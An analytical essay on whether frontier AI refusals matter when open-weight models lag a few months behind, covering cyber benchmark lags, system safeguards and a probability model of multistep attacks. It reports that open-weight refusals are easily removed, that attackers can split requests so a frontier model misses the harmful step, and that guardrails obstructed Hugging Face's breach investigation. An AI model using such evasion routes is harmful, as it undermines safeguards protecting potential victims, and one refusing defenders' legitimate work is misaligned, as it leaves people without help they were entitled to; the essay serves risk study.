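# Do frontier model refusals matter when weaker open-weight models can fill the gaps?

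## What is the dispute about?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, train them to refuse some requests, such as for help breaking into a computer network or growing a dangerous virus. These models run on the developers' own machines, and customers use them over the internet. Other developers, the leading ones now mostly Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, but a user who has downloaded one can remove its tendency to refuse. Someone refused by a frontier model can therefore try an open-weight model instead, and people who work on AI and security disagree about how much frontier model refusals achieve.

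An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Newspapers often call such models "open source", but in AI the phrase mainly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the practical advantages of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An organisation can run such a model privately and send no data back to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, pay only for the computing, and build on a tool that nobody will alter or withdraw. But a model that nobody can withdraw also stays available to criminals.

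### Refusals and the safeguards around a model

A refusal, in the strict sense, is a model's trained behaviour of declining a request it classifies as harmful. The developer trains the model until it declines such requests fairly reliably, and this behaviour is stored in the weights along with everything else the model has learned. The model usually has only the conversation to go on, so a request to find a way into a server looks much the same whether it comes from the company that owns the server or from a thief. The cybersecurity columnist Uren (2026) emphasises this problem in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that nobody can separate legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent.

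System-level safeguards operate outside the model's weights, in the service that the developer runs around it. They include classifiers (automatic filters that flag or block requests), monitoring of use, and account bans. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's strongest public model, describes one example. When the safeguards flag a query on cybersecurity or biology, the service sends it to a weaker model, which in most applications is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Security and life-science teams can apply for looser settings, including use of a sister model, Mythos 5.2. This arrangement, in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions than the public version, is called trusted access. The names Mythos and Fable mark a difference in safeguards more than in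 ability. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the first pair of models with these names, describes them as identical except that Fable limits what its users can do.

In public debate, people often use "refusal" for both kinds of protection. This loose usage matters a little, because a less capable model may answer a flagged question to Fable 5.2 instead of the question being refused. The effect on the person asking is similar, since they don't get the strongest model's help with that step.

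A downloaded model keeps its refusals but loses the developer's filters, monitoring and bans. Those safeguards work because every query passes through machines the developer controls, which doesn't happen when people run the model on their own hardware. AISI adds that the loss is permanent, since the developer cannot recall copies or fix a safeguard after someone finds a flaw in it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, acknowledged when it announced GLM-5.3 that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

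A user who wants to remove an open-weight model's built-in refusals can also do so. AISI describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights, and removing it costs very little compared with building a model. AISI's testers met few refusals from recent open-weight models even without modifying them.

A developer who plans to publish weights can also leave some of the dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this with its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training material while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the filtering. A user who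 strips the refusals from the filtered model therefore gets less hacking ability than the unfiltered version would provide. But the filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor on the same test, so the filtering slowed but did not stop the growth of freely available hacking ability.

### Uplift, marginal risk and lag

Uplift is the measured improvement in a person's performance with a model, compared with the same person or a similar one without it. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with everything else available, including other models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 novices in 100 can complete some harmful laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, 50 can do it with an open-weight model stripped of its refusals, and 60 can do it with an unrestricted frontier model. The frontier model's uplift over textbooks and search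 is then 40 novices in 100. Its marginal risk, if success at the task stands in for harm, is only 10, because 50 could already succeed with the open-weight model. If only 22 could succeed with the open-weight model, the marginal risk would be 38 and the uplift would still be 40. Much of the dispute over refusals is about how much people can already do with open-weight models, which a study that compares a frontier model only with a search engine doesn't measure.

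Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tasks, finding the earlier closed model whose score the open one matches, and counting the months between their release dates. The result depends on the tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February, a lag of four months. On AISI's longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, a lag of nearly seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index from the research group Epoch AI. For general capability, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for early 2026. None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results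 to other fields.

### The models that recur

Most of the models in the argument come from three companies. Anthropic, an American firm, makes the closed Claude models, which include the Opus, Mythos and Fable lines. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, and Moonshot AI does the same for its Kimi models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Late November 2025 | Closed, on general sale |
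| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | Closed, on general sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Closed, selected partners only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | Closed; Fable for the public with safeguards, Mythos restricted |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | Open-weight, weights in late July |
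| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | Open-weight, weights about two weeks later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Late October 2026 | Open-weight, weights public by late November |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 5 November 2026 | Closed, for trusted defenders |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | Closed; Fable for the public with safeguards, Mythos for verified users |

Two models were not released in the usual way. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale and gave it to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company's reason was that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only two weeks, while selected security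 partners worked with the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the standing registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require for their most capable cyber models, and judges that GLM-5.3's release made both sides of the dispute more credible.

At the start of December 2026, the leading closed models are Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Google's Gemini 4. The newest open-weight models come close to them in ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But similar coding ability does not guarantee similar ability in cyberattacks. In November, Barry still listed the older GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The US government's Center for AI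 Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### The two positions

One side argues that the strongest model's refusals matter because attackers need it for the hardest steps. A serious cyberattack or a biological weapon takes many steps in sequence, and all of them have to work. A competent person with ordinary tools or an older model may be able to do most of them. But if one or two steps require the frontier model, its refusal stops the project, even if the attacker can freely get help with the rest. The refusal does not have to work forever to be useful. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a window in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before attackers get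 the same capability without safeguards.

Test results from the summer of 2026 give this view some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined Moonshot's July model. In one set of 41 tasks, models had to turn a software flaw into a full exploit, which lets the attacker run code of their choosing on the target. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed none of these tasks, while the leading American models completed 20. An attacker whom the American models refused could not have completed those tasks at that date by switching to either of the two Chinese models.

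The opposing position is that anything the strongest model refuses today will be freely available within months. Uren takes this view, writing that straightforward hacking no longer needs a frontier model and that the guardrails on open-weight models are easy to remove. He concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model of Mythos 5's ability on a desktop computer, and should focus on tightening security. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He concedes that attackers cannot ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign unaided, and says the gain so far has gone to expert users, who find flaws and work through an attack faster.

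Anthropic does not dispute the forecast behind this. In announcing Project Glasswing, it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Anthropic and Uren disagree about what to do in the meantime.

Those who think refusals are symbolic also argue that they hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, suffered a breach in July 2026 that involved OpenAI's models. Axios reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate after the guardrails on American frontier models got in the way. On this argument, a criminal would have switched models even more readily, so refusals mainly burden people who follow the rules. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, goes further and says that systems which stopped one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight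 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also presents the view of a critic, Papadatos, who calls that claim overstated. Papadatos says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. This claim is about how much harm follows when a capability becomes freely available, so someone could accept it and still believe that refusals are effective at withholding the capability. After many critical vulnerabilities were disclosed in October, Lambert wrote at the end of that month that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how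 the industry handles software.

Lambert also discusses a case that complicates both sides' arguments. Within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, researchers at Epoch AI used the open-weight model to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox. Many people would have counted that work among the hard steps of an attack. But Lambert notes that finding the exploit is only one of several stages, and that an attacker would still have to plant the site and bring victims to it.

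Both positions can be right about different steps in an attack, so an example from either side rarely settles the argument. The case for refusing depends on which steps are hard for someone who already has older models, ordinary tools and perhaps a skilled friend. If the frontier model adds help only with steps that such a person could manage anyway, its refusal does little more than delay the attacker.

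The case against depends on how many months the delay lasts in practice. AISI's comparison covered closed models only up to February 2026, and the institute cautions that it does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The value of a delay also depends on the defender. Six months is ample time for a browser maker to fix a known flaw but may be very little for a hospital that has to replace its old machines.

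## How far behind are open-weight models?

In 2026 most testers put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The figure depends on the tasks, how the testers set up the model, and which open-weight model is newest at the time. For GLM-5.3 alone, results range from no lag to about eight months. Nobody appears to have published a lag in months for biology.

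### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK institute's two figures for GLM-5.2, four months and nearly seven, come from different tests. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate exercises in skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI sorts the exercises into four levels of difficulty. The easiest level has 18 tasks that a data analyst with little security knowledge could usually solve, and the hardest has eight that normally need ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels, including the hardest.

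The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 consecutive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On the network, it did worse than both GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was behind the cyber frontier even when it was released.

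An early mistake can end a long attack, so small differences in reliability matter more there than in separate exercises. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The longer lag is probably still the better guide to what a novice could achieve by leaving the model to work alone, while four months is a closer estimate for an expert who gives it one task at a time.

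The gap had narrowed since 2025, when new open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests. Weeks later, in July, UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on the same network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

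CAISI also uses ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University that covers one stage of an attack. The model receives a copy of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, with a known flaw in it, plus the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. For each of the 41 flaws, the scoring software checks for 16 milestones, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for this comparison, so a member of the public could not have got the same performance from them.

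CAISI converts such scores into dates using item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates each question's difficulty and each candidate's ability together. A gain of 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by ten. GLM-5.2's cyber ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's figure of four months. Its overall ability, which also covers software, science and mathematics, was close to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older than GLM-5.2.

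### GLM-5.3 on four tests

GLM-5.3 followed two months after GLM-5.2, and how far it was behind the frontier depends almost entirely on the test. On CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was then two months old. GLM-5.3 was well behind in Z.ai's other figures, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and Mythos 5 completed 181. With four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 and Mythos 5 another 66.

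Leading models also have similar scores near the top of CyberGym, so it measures lag poorly. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, lists 83.1 per cent for April's Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's April and June models differ by less than a point, the test cannot show which of them GLM-5.3 had caught up with.

Outside testers have roughly confirmed the ExploitBench result. Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3 at 52.1 per cent, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. CAISI's figure is about 61 per cent, though it took the best of three tries at each task and the Japanese institute allowed only one. Mythos Preview's 57.2 per cent lies between the two, so on this test GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. However, GLM-5.3 was further behind at the top end than its average indicates. It ran code of its choosing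 on 7 of the 41 tasks in the Japanese test, while the strongest American models had averaged 20 in July's joint test.

Anthropic's own comparison found a smaller gap. GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 trials, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Barry finds a longer lag. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

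The longest lag comes from a test by the security firm Irregular, described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The test had 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when an approach failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months, though this comparison is looser than one based on matching scores. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading closed models on this kind of work.

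| Test of GLM-5.3 | What the model has to do | Closed models at about the same level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Z.ai's figures | Find flaws in code and confirm them | Mythos 5, June 2026 | None |
| ExploitBench | Turn a known flaw into an attack | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | A range of cyber benchmarks | The frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
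| Irregular's scenarios | Carry a multistage attack through a network | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 8 months |

Leaving aside the index, which mixes tasks, the lag grows with the number of steps a model has to string together. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar pattern. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that tests by two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading American models at discovering vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, CAISI scored it far below those models at exploiting vulnerabilities. The testers used different methods, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, a claim that an open-weight model has "caught up" may be true of one stage of an attack but not another.

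### Why the figures differ

The gap between open-weight and frontier models can vary by field, partly because developers can focus training on one. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, Axios reports. KrASIA describes the model's progress as confined to a narrower set of abilities than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. By contrast, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), written by the model's makers, describes Mythos Preview as strong across the board as well as at security. A company that concentrates on one skill can close most of the gap in that skill with a single release while staying half a year behind in others.

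Moonshot AI filtered cyber data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. No independent cyber evaluation of the model appears to have come out by the start of December, and Moonshot's own test does not show how far it lags behind closed models.

Estimates of the gap also depend on who wrote the test and who ran it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with PortBench, in which models rewrite a working program in another programming language. CAISI had written the test itself and never published it, so no developer could have trained on the answers. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 80.1 for Mythos Preview, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. The gap looks much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software bugs, where the same three models scored 75.3, 87.1 and 89.6.

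Familiarity with public material is a problem in the cyber tests too. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and a model may have read about the flaw, the patch or a published attack during training. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on a memory of the original code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would handle code it had never seen. This does not necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is, because Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

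The companies also have money at stake. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000 per cent between their January listing and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming closer to American models. Anthropic sells closed models with restrictions, so evidence that an unrestricted rival is dangerous supports its business model. But each company also published an awkward result. Z.ai reported that its model trailed badly at building attacks, and Anthropic reported that a free model had nearly equalled one it considered too dangerous to sell.

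Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asked whether such a small model could really match the leading public American ones. The Japanese institute measured 52.1 per cent on ExploitBench, which is close enough to Z.ai's 54.4 per cent to show that the company reported its score honestly, at least on that benchmark.

The Japanese institute nearly missed that confirmation. When it first ran GLM-5.3, the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that runs and scores an attack, so any working code it had written earned no points. The institute then changed three reasoning settings in the software that passes messages to the model, including whether the software returned the model's earlier reasoning with each new message. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.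 Opus 4.8 had scored 5.22 in the institute's earlier test.

Testers call this work elicitation, meaning getting a model to show what it can do. In this case, changing three settings turned an apparent step backwards into a lead over a closed American model. Poor elicitation is more likely to make a model look weak than strong, and an attacker with time to experiment may find settings that a tester missed. The Japanese institute warned that failing to observe an ability does not show that an open-weight model lacks it. AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to tune them.

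AISI gave every model the same token limit, but attackers have to pay for tokens, and prices differ widely between models. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes completes the task, but not if it gets stuck at the same point every time.

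A larger token budget can also help a model complete harder tasks in a single attempt. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study in which GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed OpenAI model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. A cheap model with a large token budget may therefore be closer to the frontier than it appears in tests with equal token limits.

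### General ability and biology

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in general ability in early 2026, up from the three months it found in October 2025. *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's research on the subject, also includes a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning.

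CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether open-weight models are further behind in cyber or in general. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. Epoch AI estimated gaps of four months overall and six to seven months in cyber. They measured different models with different sets of tests, so it still seems uncertain which gap is larger.

These lags apply to the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. That is far too many for an ordinary home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier performance. An attacker without a suitable machine can rent one or steal access to one. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud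 accounts.

Evidence on biology is thin. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Those two models were about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out, so being a few months behind could mean that GLM-5.2 equalled them or that it fell somewhat short. The finding also combines biology with cyber.

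CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and recorded how often and in how much detail it answered, but did not check whether the answers were correct. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview scored 83.0. Answering written questions like these is very different from guiding someone through an experiment.

The cyber figure is not a reliable estimate of the lag in biology. A computer can check within minutes whether a software attack worked, so a developer can train a model through thousands of attempts, and Z.ai's approach depended on this kind of training. Laboratory work has no comparably quick and cheap check. The lag in practical biology could therefore be longer than in cyber, but this is a guess based on training methods, and no measurement supports it yet.

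### What a month of lag means

The difference in ability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. One way to measure that speed is to track the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of an expert's work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The study that agentlab-fun summarises found that the horizon for hacking tasks had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. According to 4o4-ai's account of the same research, the study used 291 new tasks with time estimates from ten security professionals, and GLM-5, Z.ai's model from February, lagged the closed frontier by 5.7 months. That lag equals one doubling, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

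When frontier models improve faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. An open-weight model that stays exactly six months behind could handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the frontier model could at the slower pace, and about 40 per cent as long at the faster pace. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not say whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

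Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year on its general index since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag should amount to a little under five points, but the average gap Epoch AI measured in early 2026 was eight. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Frontier progress comes in steps, so an open-weight model that is a few months behind by the calendar can be most of a year behind in ability.

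The jump in April was the starkest case. In a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Anthropic counted two successes in several hundred attempts for Opus 4.6 and 181 successes for Mythos Preview, released two months later, according to figures in the Hugging Face forum post. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn separate flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, after a seemingly short lag of four months, but that only brought the open-weight model level with the frontier as it stood before the April jump.

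The argument about refusals depends more on what the matched model could do than on its age. When GLM-5.2 reached the level of Opus 4.6, attackers gained an unmonitored version of something Anthropic already sold to the public. Mythos Preview was not on general sale, so an open-weight model of equal skill gives attackers something they could not previously buy. If Anthropic's comparison is right, attackers gained that level of skill at building exploits when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a little under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Irregular's results suggest that open-weight models are further behind at carrying a long attack through a network.

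An average lag is also a poor guide to when a model will cross such a line. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that advanced skill at building exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, which didn't reach the top tier of ExploitBench on any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 had by then been free to download for about a month, and on 30 October the institute reported that it reached the top tier on eight tasks.

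## When does refusing one step stop the whole project?

Refusing a single step can stop most attempts at a harmful project, but only if the step is hard, the attacker has no good substitute for the frontier model, failed tries set the attacker back a lot, and the model recognises the request as harmful. A small calculation with made-up figures illustrates how much each condition matters.

### A project with one hard step

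Suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of completing this pipeline is the product of the chances of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier ones have. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for cyberattacks and calls it an AND-gate, because the attack needs every step to succeed.

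At each step, the attacker uses the best model that will comply. An open-weight model with its refusals removed succeeds at the five steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. A frontier model would succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8. The difference is at most 0.1 on each of the first four steps, but 0.6 on the fifth.

An attacker using only the open-weight model completes the project about 12 per cent of the time. With a frontier model that refused nothing, the attacker would succeed 62 per cent of the time. If the frontier model refuses only the fifth step, the attacker has to use the open-weight model for that step, and the chance of success drops to 15 per cent. If it also refuses the four easy steps, the chance drops only to 12 per cent. If it refuses the four easy steps but helps with the fifth, the attacker succeeds 47 per cent of the time.

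The developer gets more than nine-tenths of the available protection by refusing one step in five, if it refuses the right one. The share of harmful requests a model refuses is therefore a poor measure of protection. In one case, the model refuses four requests out of five and the attacker still succeeds 47 per cent of the time.

More generally, refusing one step lowers the project's chance by

F × (p_frontier − p_substitute)

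where F is the product of the chances of all the other steps. For the fifth step this is 0.77 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 46 percentage points. For the third step it is 0.69 × (0.9 − 0.8), or 7 points. A step at which both models usually fail is certainly hard, but refusing to help with it changes little.

Now suppose a new open-weight model raises the chance of success at the fifth step from 0.2 to 0.7. The frontier model and its refusals are unchanged, but an attacker it refuses at every step now completes the project 41 per cent of the time.

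| What the frontier model refuses | Project's chance if the open-weight model has a 0.2 chance at step five | Project's chance if it has a 0.7 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 62% |
| Only steps one to four | 47% | 47% |
| Only step five | 15% | 54% |
| Everything | 12% | 41% |

Refusing everything now lowers the attacker's chance of success by 21 percentage points, compared with 50 before, so the effect is much smaller but still more than symbolic.

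The fifth step is this pipeline's bottleneck. Researchers identify bottlenecks in different ways. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), which draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the framework's working test is whether a step takes at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources. Murray and colleagues prefer to consider how likely the step is to succeed, which they think may suit more kinds of risk. The two tests can give different results. A long, routine step may take much of the attacker's resources but almost never fail, so refusing to help with it makes the attack slower and more expensive but hardly less likely to work.

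### Substitutes

An open-weight model is only one possible substitute. If the attacker knows a specialist who would succeed at the fifth step 80 per cent of the time, the project has a 47 per cent chance of success even if the frontier model refuses everything. But a specialist is harder to find than an open-weight model, and may want money, refuse too, or go to the police. Refusals therefore probably hinder people working alone more than they hinder well-connected groups.

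A different route to the same result is also a substitute. Anterola and colleagues give the example of getting into a network, where the attacker can either trick an employee with a phishing message or exploit a software flaw. The step fails only if both routes fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − p_phishing)(1 − p_flaw). If phishing works half the time and exploiting a flaw works 60 per cent of the time with a frontier model's help, the attacker gets in 80 per cent of the time. If the frontier model refuses and the chance of exploiting a flaw falls to 10 per cent, the attacker still gets in 55 per cent of the time.

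The attacker also has to be able to find and use the substitute. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine when a developer could lower its safeguards to match an equally capable rival's without increasing the risk of misuse. Bad actors would have to know about the rival's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Switching from a closed model to an open one, for instance, may take computing power and technical skill that some attackers lack.

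Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. This has made switching easier in one respect, because an attacker can download one of these models instead of disabling the safeguards themselves.

### Retries

So far the attacker has had only one try at each step. With several independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each try and n is the number of tries. An attacker who makes ten tries at a step with a 0.2 chance succeeds at least once 89 per cent of the time. If the attacker can try the fifth step ten times, refusing that step lowers the project's chance only from 77 to 69 per cent, a drop of 8 points instead of the 46 with a single try.

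Retries help this much only when a failed attempt has few consequences and the attacker can tell that it failed. An attacker building an exploit can test it on a private copy of the program, see quickly whether it works, and try again. Ten runs of AISI's simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost only about $12. Anterola and colleagues note that success on that network also rose by up to 59 per cent as the tokens per run increased from 10 million to 100 million, with no plateau. On a live network, however, a failed attack may alert the people defending it.

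Laboratory work lacks such a quick check, and a single try may take weeks and use up materials that are hard to replace. An attacker who can make only two tries at a step, each with a 0.2 chance of success, has a 36 per cent chance of completing it.

For this reason, bottlenecks may last longer in laboratory work than in software. An attacker who can try a step ten times is more likely than not to get through it once the open-weight model's chance per try reaches about 7 per cent, whereas an attacker with only one try needs that chance to reach 50 per cent. As open-weight models improve, they will usually pass 7 per cent well before they pass 50. This argument would weaken if laboratory work became easy to repeat.

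The tries also have to be independent. A success rate of one in five could mean that the model has a 20 per cent chance on every try at every target, or that it always succeeds against one target in five and never against the others. In the second case, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing. A criminal who will rob any company can still move on to another one, but someone set on attacking one particular hospital has no other target to try.

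### Recognising the request

A model can refuse the hard step only if it, or a filter around it, recognises the request as harmful. The hard step may look like ordinary engineering, while the easy steps, such as writing a ransom note, may be the most incriminating. A developer whose safeguards catch only the obvious requests gets the 47 per cent result. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrates that attackers can also cause this deliberately, by sending the hard but innocent-looking parts to a frontier model and the rest to a weaker one.

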